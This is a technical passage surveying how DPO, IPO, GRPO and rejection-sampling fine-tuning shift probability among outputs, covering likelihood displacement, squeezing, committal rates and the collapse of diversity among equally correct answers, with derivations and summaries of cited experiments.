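Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account, based on the downward push on the rejected output. Suppose a softmax gives three tokens, X, Y and R, probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and training lowers the log-probability of R by gradient steps on the logits. The logits of X and Y rise in proportion to their probabilities, so a step of size 1 adds 0.80 to X's logit and 0.19 to Y's, and subtracts 0.99 from R's. X's probability rises to 0.884, while Y's falls to 0.114 and R's to 0.002.

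R had only 0.01 to lose, yet X gained 0.084. Nearly all of it came from Y, which the update was not aimed at. In general, for a small step of size s, the log-probability of any token i other than R changes by

s × (p_i + p_R − Σ p²)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The most likely token other than R always gains. A rarer token loses if p_i + p_R is less than Σ p², which happens when the distribution is already peaked and R is unlikely. If X, Y and R instead start at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the sum of squares is 0.38 and Y gains.

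DPO also pushes the chosen token up, so when the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the terms that cause squeezing cancel exactly, as in the single-pair derivation. Squeezing remains only after the two outputs diverge, where the rejected output's contexts receive a downward push with no matching upward one. This can lower the chosen output's probability only if shared parameters carry the change into other contexts. Razin and colleagues' one-token outputs share a single context, so simple squeezing can't explain why the chosen output's probability fell, but overlap between token representations can.

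Ren and Sutherland tested their account on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the chosen and rejected responses, they tracked paraphrases, answers to other questions and random sentences, and found that all of them lost probability during DPO. At each position in the chosen response, they also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so next-token distributions became much more peaked, as squeezing predicts. But these tokens don't form a single output, because each follows the text of the chosen response rather than the previous most likely token. The measurement therefore doesn't show whether a particular complete answer gained the lost probability, or how the shares of correct answers changed.

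Their intervention is better evidence about the cause. They first fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely, and then ran DPO. Other responses lost probability more slowly than in the ordinary pipeline, and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. This model's win rate against the ordinary pipeline rose from 47% before DPO to 69% after four epochs with ChatGPT as judge, and from 47% to 60% with Claude as judge.

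### What later work changed

DPO often causes displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that many chosen responses in the training set had lost a lot of probability after a single epoch. Basing the loss on a different divergence made the drops smaller. Yang and colleagues found that the average log-probability of chosen responses also fell on test data. They reduced this drop by giving the rejected response's term less weight in the loss, but the model then ranked pairs correctly somewhat less often.

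The probability of the chosen outputs doesn't have to fall, although some researchers have argued that it does. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes their argument, which rests on the reference drift. Averaged over samples from the reference model, ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] equals −KL(π₀‖π), which is never positive. If the chosen outputs are typical samples from the reference model, perhaps because the developer has just fine-tuned it on them, their average log-probability can't rise. But if they are the better ones among the reference model's samples, they can gain probability, as A does in the four-answer example, while the rejected ones lose it.

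Work on models that process images and text also suggests that unlikely rejected outputs contribute to squeezing. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), squeezing arises when the rejected response is already easy to tell apart from the chosen one, because DPO's σ factor doesn't shrink enough to stop the downward push on the rejected response. A small β makes this worse. The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated push, not to preference training itself.

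*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as two names for one effect. Separating them is more useful, because squeezing can take probability from other outputs while the chosen output's probability stays about the same. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a variant of DPO with an added fine-tuning term left the chosen responses' implicit reward, a scaled log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, between −0.072 and +0.052. The rejected responses' reward fell to −14.2. The paper describes this as consistent with squeezing, although the two rewards alone don't show which outputs gained probability.

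### Downward pushes in GRPO

GRPO also pushes down the probability of wrong outputs, and Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement caused by this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight outputs, made one GRPO update to the original model, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct outputs. The correct outputs gained very little probability on some questions and lost probability on others, and the researchers call both cases lazy likelihood displacement. When they repeated the update without the downward pushes, the correct outputs usually gained much more.

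The most affected questions tended to have wrong outputs that were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. This fits the similarity account, and Deng and colleagues derive a condition much like Razin and colleagues' score. Ren and Sutherland co-authored the study, so it extends their earlier work rather than independently replicating it. The downward pushes also had benefits. On some questions the correct outputs gained more probability with them, and training without them lowered average test performance by 1.3%.

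Both accounts can also apply at once. For models that call a search tool, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that correct outputs gain less probability, or lose it, when wrong outputs are unlikely and also when wrong outputs have hidden vectors similar to those of correct ones. *ANCORA* (2026) adds that a small group of samples concentrates the downward push on the few wrong outputs in the group, instead of spreading it over all possible errors. Correct outputs that share parameters with those few are then pushed down most.

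Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing limits variety under GRPO. They say penalising an unlikely token mainly enlarges the softmax's normalising constant, which lowers the dominant token's probability least. This can't be the whole mechanism, because a larger constant lowers every probability by the same percentage. The dominant token gains because its logit rises most. At positions where all outputs in a group share the same preceding text, GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the squeezing terms cancel as they do in DPO. They can remain only after the outputs diverge.

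Their evidence is also indirect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that pass@128 on a set of competition problems did not rise steadily with more training. Many other things could cause that, and pass@128 does not depend on how probability is divided among correct answers. They also trained a smaller model by alternating GRPO with training on the model's own outputs, favouring unlikely ones. Its pass@128 on another competition set was 63.3%, 10 points higher than with plain GRPO. The added training helped, but this result does not show that it did so by reversing a squeeze.

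A correct solution can also lose probability without squeezing or shared parameters if it begins like a wrong one. Suppose again that geometry succeeds on 10% of attempts and algebra on 90%. A DPO pair that ranks a correct algebra solution above a failed geometry attempt lowers the probability of starting with geometry, which makes every correct geometry solution less likely too. A GRPO group with mostly failed geometry attempts has the same effect. These correct solutions can lose probability even if they don't appear in the pair or group.

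## Does the early leader win, or does chance decide?

The feedback loop and random drift can both leave GRPO or repeated RFT with a single correct answer, so a loss of variety doesn't show which one caused it. They differ in which answer survives and in the effect of larger groups. The table gives their predictions for a policy that starts with shares of 60/30/10.

| Measurement over many runs | If updates favour the leader | If chance decides |
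|---|---|---|
| Which answer wins | A, nearly every time | A in 60% of runs, B in 30%, C in 10% |
| A's average share during training | Rises | Stays at 60% |
| Differences between runs at the same accuracy | Small | Large, and growing |
| Effect of larger groups | Same loss of variety at a given accuracy, with a more reliable winner | Slower loss of variety, with the same odds of winning |
| Two answers that start level | Luck gives one a lead, which updates then enlarge | Either can win, and leads come and go |

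A's average share is the most practical thing to measure because it doesn't require training until one answer has won. On the exact path for logit updates, that share has reached 74% by the time accuracy is 90%. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, the initial leader won every run with an unequal start. Larger batches slowed fixation in the simulations by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar.

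### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied whether a run of luck can fix the outcome for good. They consider a single choice among actions with fixed rewards, and suppose that sampling returns the same action a every time. The committal rate measures how fast the policy then commits to a:

κ(a) = the largest α for which t^α × [1 − π_t(a)] stays bounded as t grows

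where π_t(a) is the probability of a after t samples. (Strictly, κ is the supremum of such α.) If the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

The threshold is 1 because the chance of never sampling anything but a is the product π₁(a) × π₂(a) × π₃(a) and so on. This product stays above zero only if the probabilities of sampling something else at each step, 1 − πₜ(a), have a finite sum. If they shrink like 1/t^α, the sum is finite when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1. An update rule with a rate above 1 on some worse action can therefore sample only that action forever. Mei and colleagues prove that a rate of at most 1 on every worse action is necessary for certain convergence to the best one. It isn't sufficient, since a rule that never changes the policy has a rate of 0 but doesn't converge to the best action.

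Suppose each step samples one action a with reward r. Ordinary gradient ascent raises its logit by ηr(1 − π(a)), so the steps shrink as a becomes more likely, and the rate is 1. Natural gradient ascent raises the logit by ηr/π(a), which is never less than ηr, so the rate is infinite. With exact gradients, natural gradient ascent is clearly the better method, because it reaches the best action exponentially fast. With sampled gradients, it has a positive probability of converging to any action, including the worst, while ordinary gradient ascent converges to the best action in probability. Mei and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why practical methods related to natural gradient ascent, such as PPO, give different results with different random seeds.

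Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 60%, the reward is 1, and the learning rate is 1, which is unrealistically high. Under natural gradient ascent, drawing the rarer answer once raises its probability to 89%, and the chance of drawing only that answer forever, counting from the first draw, is about 33%. Under ordinary gradient ascent, drawing it once raises its probability to 69%. The chance of drawing only that answer is then 12% over ten draws and about 1% over a thousand, and it approaches zero as the number of draws grows.

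The theorems assume a unique best action and rewards without noise, so they don't directly cover equally good answers. The argument about endless runs still applies, because it depends only on what happens when one answer keeps coming up. Sampled natural gradient ascent can therefore, by chance, settle on any one of the correct answers. Even at a rate of 1, where the other answers keep turning up occasionally, one answer's share can still approach 100%. For exact ordinary gradients, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that probability concentrates on the set of best options, but doesn't establish how it ends up divided among them.

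GRPO differs from both of these rules. It makes no update when all the answers in a group are identical and correct, so its committal rate is 0 with either kind of gradient. For repeated RFT, the rate depends on how closely each round fits its data. The rate is 1 with small gradient steps, but an exact refit to N copies of one answer gives that answer all the probability at once. A lucky run is therefore more likely to lock in an answer permanently under heavily fitted RFT than under GRPO.

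### Which solution format takes over

In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues provide the best evidence from language models on which type of output wins. They pretrained models from scratch so that they knew which kinds of solution were in each model's pretraining data, then trained them on GSM8K problems with a 0-or-1 reward. The pretraining data included up to three recognisable formats: a Python function with a fixed name (from TinyGSM), code between special tags (from OpenMathInstruct1), and ordinary prose (from OpenMathInstruct2). Under PPO, models usually settled on one format within the first pass over the training problems.

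| Formats in the pretraining data | Winner with 150 million parameters | Winner with 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Python function, tagged code (4 copies) | Python function | Tagged code |
| Python function, prose | Python function | Prose |
| All three | Python function | Prose |

The most common format did not always win. In the smaller model from the first row, Python functions took over even though they made up only 28% of outputs at the start, while tagged code made up 62%. This is compatible with the feedback loop, which depends on each format's share of the correct outputs. If functions were right more than 2.2 times as often as tagged code, they already made up more of the correct outputs. A difference in success rates could also explain the takeover without the feedback loop. When a policy chooses between two formats with fixed success rates, the more accurate format always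 has a positive advantage and the other a negative one, so the more accurate format gains probability however rare it is.

When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of tagged code in pretraining, the model started with a similar mixture of formats. This time tagged code took over, even though the functions were again more accurate, and overall accuracy fell. For both pretraining mixtures, the same format won under GRPO as under PPO. Since the two algorithms drew different samples, this suggests that the starting checkpoint mattered more than luck, though two runs per checkpoint are too few to be confident.

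The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three formats is another exception. It moved to prose, its least common format at the start, even though its Python functions were more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in natural language. If so, the winner may depend on how quickly each format improves during training, which can't be predicted from its initial share or accuracy. Early leads could also reverse. With GRPO, the smaller model trained on all three formats first moved towards prose and then switched to functions, while its accuracy dropped and later recovered.

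The strength of the KL penalty affected how completely one format took over. For the same smaller model, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 under PPO preserved some prose outputs. Pass@1 was about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable instead of declining. Setting β to zero gave much the same results as 0.001. GRPO still converged to functions at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO including the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Expert iteration, which repeats RFT but restarts from the original model each round, shifted only mildly towards one format.

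No two of these formats were equally good, so the experiments can't show how training breaks a tie. A closer case is a model pretrained only on Python functions, which began with a mixture of quotation-mark styles around its explanatory comments. PPO training made it use one style consistently. The style doesn't affect what the code returns, although it could be correlated with something that does.

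### When agreement is the reward

In test-time reinforcement learning there is no checker. The policy samples a group of answers and gets a reward for those that match the most frequent one. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simplified version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is just its own probability p. For any two answers, natural gradient ascent then gives

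d/dt ln(p_a/p_b) = p_a − p_b

So with agreement rewards, the more likely answer gains on the others even under the update that is neutral when a checker supplies the rewards. This is also the winner-takes-all equation that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar proposed for STaR, in the case where the policy makes no errors, but it fits agreement rewards much better than STaR.

Hwang and Hwang add an exploration term of strength c, which pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all n answers. With ordinary gradient ascent, each logit moves at a rate of

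p_i(p_i − Σ p²) + c(1/n − p_i)

If one answer has probability M and the others are equal, the two terms balance when c = M(1 − M) × n/(n − 1). The right-hand side equals 1/n when all answers are equally likely and peaks at n/(4(n − 1)) when M is one half. These two values separate three regimes. For ten answers they are 0.10 and 0.278:

- Below 0.10, the policy commits to one answer, and from almost every start it is the one that was most likely initially.
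- Above 0.278, every start ends with equal probabilities.
- Between them, the start matters. At c = 0.2, a leader that begins above about 24% grows to 76%, while one that begins below 24% loses its lead.

In the experiments, outcomes in the middle regime also depended on the random seed, the learning rate and the optimiser. Chance therefore matters most near a boundary between two outcomes, and much less when one answer has a clear lead.

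Hwang and Hwang also tested free-form answers to 128 problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition problems. Without exploration, 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess had collapsed to one answer by step 200, across six seeds. A bonus for rare answers reduced this to under 2%. The bonus raised pass@32 from 0.56 to 0.71 but lowered pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.37.

They prove that, for a single problem with separate logits, exploration that treats all answers alike can't change the order of the answers' probabilities, so it can't change which one leads. When they trained a language model on 64 multiple-choice questions, it settled on the same letter for most of them, and on some questions it switched letters after it had already collapsed to one.

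### What shared parameters change

Neither account covers switches like these, because both leave out the parameters that prompts share. In a simple model, the log-ratio of algebra to geometry on each prompt is a prompt-specific term plus λ times a shared parameter. Each update then changes a prompt's log-ratio by that prompt's own push plus λ² times the sum of the pushes from all prompts. With 100 prompts, an average push of 0.1 towards algebra and λ² = 0.1, the shared part is 1.0, which would outweigh a push of 0.3 towards geometry on a prompt where geometry leads. Algebra could then win on that prompt, even though each prompt's own push favours its leader. Independent random pushes of size 0.1 would mostly cancel, leaving a shared part of only about 0.1, so sharing strengthens a consistent lead far more than it strengthens luck.

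Luck becomes important again when the leads on different prompts cancel. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies this case with majority-vote rewards and N problems that have two possible answers, half of them leaning each way. Each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a signal from every problem. If N is large, a small random imbalance has time to grow before individual problems settle, and every problem can end with the same answer. This happens above roughly

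N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the random imbalance, F(a) is the speed at which a problem with initial confidence a commits to its answer, and F\* is the maximum speed. In one simulated setting the threshold was about 536 problems. At 584, runs with identical settings ended differently because of sampling noise alone, and the outcome was decided within about the first 100 passes over the data. Larger groups raised the threshold, whereas using more problems per batch had only a logarithmic effect.

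Ding also trained small transformers to compare sums of digits. Networks built without a shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back made them collapse. This is strong evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse when agreement is the reward. The evidence is weaker when the reward comes from a checker. Ding cites work by Fan and colleagues, who found that finite batches favour whichever solutions happen to appear and that the effect spreads between related questions. However, their calculation covers only one update and two questions.

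### An experiment that would decide

Different models settle on different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven commercial models, combining four answers from each model in a pair. Every combination contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from either model alone did on average. But the models differ in pretraining, so chance may not be the only cause. Separating the effects of pretraining and chance would require training many times from one checkpoint, changing only the random seed, and recording which solution wins each time.

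ModeBench is well suited to this question because its checker identifies each solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues already trained five seeds per condition and sampled 32 outputs per test problem at regular intervals. Five seeds are too few, however, because an answer with a 60% chance of winning each run would win all five about 8% of the time. With 20 seeds, it would win every run only about once in 27,000 attempts. More prompts can't replace more seeds, because prompts in the same run share parameters, so their results aren't independent.

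The researcher would estimate the starting shares from about a thousand samples per prompt, then train with groups of different sizes, for example 8, 32 and 128 outputs. They would compare the runs at equal accuracy. If chance determines which output wins, each fourfold increase in group size should cut the loss of variety per update to about a quarter. If updates favour the leader, A's average share should rise by about the same amount at every group size.

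Some runs should also train on a single prompt. If the initial leader wins when its prompt is trained alone but loses when hundreds of others are added, the cause is shared parameters, not the feedback loop on that prompt.

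## How the choice of sampled pairs and repeated rounds change DPO

Before running DPO, a developer has to decide which outputs to compare, how often each appears, and whether to generate new pairs as the policy changes. These decisions can change how the policy divides probability among A, B and C, even though the checker accepts all three.

### Why a one-sided pair has no stopping point

DPO shares its KL-penalised optimum with reward training only if the better output sometimes loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output with a reward of 1 beats one with a reward of 0 in only 73% of comparisons, and the DPO loss is then lowest at a finite margin, 1/β. But when a checker labels the pairs, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, so the loss for the pair "A over D", −ln σ(β × margin), keeps falling however large the margin gets. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A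 General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimum therefore gives the losing output a probability of zero, whatever the KL strength.

Human judgements cause the same problem when there are few of them. An output that people prefer 80% of the time wins all of five comparisons about a third of the time, and with a single label per pair, one output always wins every comparison with the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three actions, a uniform reference model and one label per pair. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. At every KL strength they tried, DPO moved all the probability to the first action.

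β still affects how long this takes. With separate logits and one pair, the margin m after training time t satisfies

e^(βm) + βm = 1 + 2β²t

Reaching a margin of 20 takes about 420 units of time at β = 0.1 and about 44,000 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore slows the policy's departure from the reference model but doesn't limit how far it goes. Early stopping can limit it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reward training is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

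Their own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a target:

loss = (margin − 1/(2β))²

IPO's target is 1 at β = 0.5 and 5 at β = 0.1, and overshooting it raises the loss. If two answers start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner 73% of the probability at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO pushes the winner's probability toward 100% in both cases. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also credits the squared loss with keeping the policy near the reference model.

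### How sampling enters the optimum

IPO is also easier to analyse. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, suppose that both outputs in a pair come independently from a sampling distribution μ. If W(y) is the probability that y beats an output drawn from μ, the IPO optimum is

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( W(y)/β )

This is exponential tilting with a win rate in place of the reward. A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with, so the choice of sampled pairs affects the optimum even with unlimited data.

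Suppose the best of three outputs beats the second 60% of the time and the third 90% of the time, and the second beats the third 85% of the time. If μ samples all three equally, the win rates of the top two differ by 0.083. If μ samples them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the difference is 0.095. At β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the ratio of the top two outputs' probabilities by 5.3 in the first case and 6.7 in the second. Comparisons with the worst output do little to separate the top two, because both win most of them.

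Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for preferences that follow one ranking and never weaken as outputs get further apart in it. Sampling more from the top of the ranking widens the gap between two outputs' win rates if the better one's advantage comes mainly from comparisons with strong outputs. In the example, the second and third outputs fail this condition, and the gap between their win rates shrinks from 0.333 to 0.320. The condition does hold among a few good, sufficiently separated outputs that are far ahead of a long tail of bad ones.

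The theorem doesn't explain concentration among equally good answers. If A, B and C always beat D, and each beats the other two half the time, all three have the same win rate under any μ. IPO then keeps their 60/30/10 shares.

The results for DPO are weaker. At its optimum, each output's real win rate against sampled opponents equals the win rate that the policy implies. If the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, one set of scores matches every pair, and the choice of opponents makes no difference. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which DPO's optimum is independent of sampling. Their results on concentration show only that certain weighted averages of the gaps between outputs fall when sampling moves slightly towards uniform or towards the lowest-scored output, and the proof assumes the gaps are already large. They do not prove any result for DPO about the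 gap between two particular outputs.

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the choice of sampled pairs can still affect how fast DPO converges. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies this with exact gradients, a separate logit for each output, and rewards between 0 and 1. With uniform sampling, its bound on the remaining error after T updates is 0.588 to the power T, or 0.07 after five. Mixing in pairs to which the current policy assigns very unequal probabilities lowers the five-update bound to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, without changing the policy that DPO converges to.

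### Pair frequencies when the checker decides

A checker's preferences fall outside that guarantee, because no finite scores make a correct answer win every time. Suppose the stored data contain only the pairs "A over D", "B over D" and "C over D", with frequencies f_A, f_B and f_C. With one logit per answer, each pair pushes D down and its own correct answer up:

dz_a/dt = β × f_a × σ(−β × margin_a)

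The difference between two correct answers' margins changes at a rate of

β × [ f_a σ(−β × margin_a) − f_b σ(−β × margin_b) ]

If A appears more often than B, A's margin grows faster at first. A larger margin weakens each further push, so the pushes on A and B become more equal. For large margins, σ(−β × margin) is close to exp(−β × margin), and the two pushes balance when

β × (margin_A − margin_B) = ln(f_A/f_B)

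In the long run, training therefore multiplies the reference ratio of A to B by (f_A/f_B)^(1/β). If A and B appear equally often, the ratio stays at its reference value throughout training. If A appears twice as often as B, the multiplier is 4 at β = 0.5 and 1,024 at β = 0.1.

The table compares this limit with the shares when accuracy reaches 99%. A developer who samples from the reference model and picks a correct output at random gets frequencies of 60/30/10.

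| Pair frequencies (A / B / C) | β | Shares at 99% accuracy | Shares after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.5 | 78 / 19 / 3 | 88 / 11 / 0.4 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.1 | 80 / 17 / 3 | 99.95 / 0.05 / 0 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 0.1 | 33 / 34 / 33 | 0 / 0.3 / 99.7 |

The limit is far beyond any real training run. At β = 0.1 with frequencies of 60/30/10, the ratio of A to B gets halfway to its limit, on a logarithmic scale, only when D's probability has fallen to about one in 7 billion. Halving the remaining distance takes about 16 times as much training. The column for 99% accuracy is more informative in practice, and β makes little difference there. In the last row, extra pairs for the rare answer make A, B and C nearly equally likely by 99% accuracy, although unlimited training would give C almost all the probability.

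IPO's optimum doesn't depend on these frequencies, provided each answer appears at least once. All three margins can reach their common target of 1/(2β) together, so the optimum keeps the reference ratios.

An answer that is never sampled is a problem for both methods. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of unsampled outputs. If each answer has its own logit and C is never sampled, C's logit would stay where it started while A's and B's kept rising, so C's probability would shrink towards zero.

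Pairs of two correct answers, A and B, can override these effects. If the data also contain "A over B" and "B over A" equally often, those pairs keep pulling the ratio of A's probability to B's back to its reference value after the gradients from the D pairs have faded. But if a single label ranks A above B and no other label contradicts it, A's margin over B also has no limit.

### Drawing new pairs from the current policy

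In online DPO, the pairs come from the current policy, so an answer that becomes more likely also appears in more pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to mathematics problems in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They drew the chosen output at random from the correct outputs and the rejected output at random from the wrong ones, and skipped prompts whose outputs were all correct or all wrong.

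With this way of choosing pairs, online DPO becomes a close relative of GRPO. Suppose that the reference model is replaced by the current policy at every step, so that the margin is always zero and the σ factor is always one half. The expected gradient of ln π(chosen) is ∇ρ/ρ, and that of ln π(rejected) is −∇ρ/(1 − ρ). Subtracting them gives an expected update of

(β/2) × Q × ∇ρ / [ρ(1 − ρ)]

where Q is the chance that a group contains both a correct and a wrong output. With groups of two, Q is 2ρ(1 − ρ) and the update is simply β∇ρ. Whatever the group size, the direction is ∇ρ, as it is for GRPO and repeated RFT. With one logit per answer, online DPO therefore follows the same path from 60/30/10, on which A has 88% of the correct probability at 99% accuracy. Stored pairs from the reference model would leave it with about 80%.

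A's lead over B, measured as ln(p_A/p_B), grows at the rate (β/2) × Q × (A's share − B's share). Q stays near one until wrong outputs become too rare to appear in most groups, so with large groups the lead can keep growing even when accuracy is high.

Keeping the original reference model slows this growth but doesn't stop it at ordinary values of β. If A's lead has grown by a factor of g since the start, the σ factor can divide A's push relative to B's by at most g^β, while A's higher frequency in the pairs multiplies it by g times the original ratio. So when β is 1 or less, A always receives the larger expected push, as long as the group supplies a pair.

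### Replacing the reference model between rounds

Iterative DPO often uses the policy from one round as the reference model for the next, which Kim and colleagues give as the standard online algorithm. Chen and colleagues study the long-run behaviour of iterative DPO using two settings. The refresh weight α runs from 0, which keeps the original reference model, to 1, which replaces it entirely with the current policy. The on-policy weight λ is the fraction of samples that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. In their analysis, training reaches the optimum in each round.

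For IPO, one round changes the log-ratio of two answers to

α × (current log-ratio) + (1 − α) × (original reference log-ratio) + [W(a) − W(b)]/β

If the win rates stayed the same, the log-ratio would settle at the original reference value plus [W(a) − W(b)] / [β(1 − α)]. A refresh weight of α = 0.9 therefore has the same effect as dividing the KL strength β by ten. At α = 1, each round adds another [W(a) − W(b)]/β to the log-ratio, so the gap grows without limit.

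The conditions below use β as the KL strength, the inverse of the paper's β. In the cycle, each of three answers beats the next with probability ½ + a, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the reference model is uniform. N is the largest singular value of the preference matrix after subtracting ½ from every entry, and it measures how far the preferences are from coin flips. For DPO, m is the probability that the fixed source causes an answer to be sampled, taken for the answer where this probability is lowest, and s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap between scores.

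| Long-run behaviour | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillates around equal probabilities in the three-answer cycle | α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1 | α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1 |
| Converges from any start | α + λN/(2β) < 1 | α + λ/(βm²s) < 1 |
| All probability goes to the top answer of a strict ranking | α = 1 | α = 1 |

Suppose each answer in the cycle wins 70% of the time, all samples come from the current policy, and the reference model stays fixed. IPO then oscillates when β is below 0.115, and DPO when β is below about 0.46, which includes the common setting of 0.1. IPO is guaranteed to converge when β is above 0.17. The guarantee for DPO is much less useful because, with four answers, a uniform fixed source and λ = 0.5, it requires a β of at least 128. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so DPO may well converge at far lower values. Such cycles can arise when people judge answers by several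 criteria, but not when a consistent checker judges them.

The collapse results require strict differences between the ranked answers. Equally good answers have the same win rate, so exact optimisation preserves the ratio of their probabilities in every round, even with full refresh.

With few labels, chance can break the tie between two equally good answers. Suppose each round of IPO at β = 0.1 compares them using five coin-flip labels. One answer must win at least three of the five, and the resulting log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 2.2. This error doesn't accumulate if the reference model stays fixed. With full refresh, the standard deviation after ten rounds is about 7 if the labels are new each time, and about 22 if the developer reuses them. A log-ratio of 7 means one answer is over 1,000 times as likely as the other. Early luck in the labels can have a lasting effect because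 replacing the reference model removes the pull back towards the original ratio.

### Simulations from human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on HelpSteer, a collection of 35,331 model responses that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They built 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. They kept the 4,924 sets with a consistent ranking of the required kind and the 118 with a cycle, and discarded the rest. They computed 3,000 rounds for each remaining set, starting from equal probabilities.

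In the ranked sets, a larger α or a smaller β moved the final entropy towards zero under IPO. Under DPO, β had a stronger effect than α. In the cyclic sets, a smaller β or a larger λ strengthened the oscillations under both methods, while α affected them under IPO but had little effect under DPO.

More on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy of the ranked sets under both methods, which doesn't fit well with the paper's warning that on-policy sampling promotes collapse. That warning comes from a lower bound for IPO that contains λ. But the formula for one round shows that the gaps accumulate even when λ is zero, and the corresponding bound for DPO doesn't improve with λ. For strictly ranked answers, weak regularisation and reference refresh are better supported as causes of collapse than on-policy sampling.

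These simulations used four-by-four matrices rather than trained language models. The cycles also come partly from how the preferences were constructed, because comparing different pairs on different qualities can create a cycle even when the scores for each quality are consistent. The simulations confirm that the predicted behaviour occurs with preferences derived from real ratings, but they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

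### Diversity in trained models

DPO improves accuracy more when new pairs are sampled during training. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and raised its MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.7% with online DPO. GRPO reached 58.1%. DPO with new outputs generated only once every 100 updates reached 58.9%, so developers can get the same benefit without sampling at every step.

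The loss of variety is clearest in an experiment by an overlapping team. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked the same Llama model for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. Any correctly formatted output earned a reward of 1. This resembles the four-answer example, with one prompt and many equally good outputs. DPO trained on pairs of one valid and one invalid output, and RFT trained on valid outputs. The last column below estimates the number of distinct values per attribute among 10,000 outputs, based on the percentages in the other two columns.

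| Training | Valid outputs | Distinct values as a share of valid outputs | Distinct values per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| One-off RFT | 99.6% | 17.4% | 1,740 |
| Repeated RFT | 99.5% | 17.1% | 1,700 |
| Offline DPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | 850 |

The apparent loss of variety under offline DPO may not be real. The trained model produced more than twice as many valid outputs as the starting model, and larger samples contain a higher share of repeats, so the share of distinct values would fall even if the underlying distribution stayed the same. Comparing offline with online DPO avoids this problem because nearly all outputs from both were valid, and online pairs cut variety by more than half relative to offline pairs.

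The feedback loop predicts this result, and the error rates are also consistent with it. Online DPO left about 1 invalid output in 10,000, compared with 46 in 10,000 for repeated RFT, and on the exact path for logit updates, most variety disappears as the last few errors are eliminated. But the methods stopped at different points in training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the update rule from the effect of further training.

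The drop in variety measured at the DPO stage also depends partly on how much variety earlier training left. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two model lineages, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think lineage lost most of its variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct lineage lost most during DPO. DPO slightly increased the Think model's variety on three mathematics and coding tasks, and the Instruct model's on GSM8K. The paper suggests that DPO can partly correct a distribution that has already collapsed.

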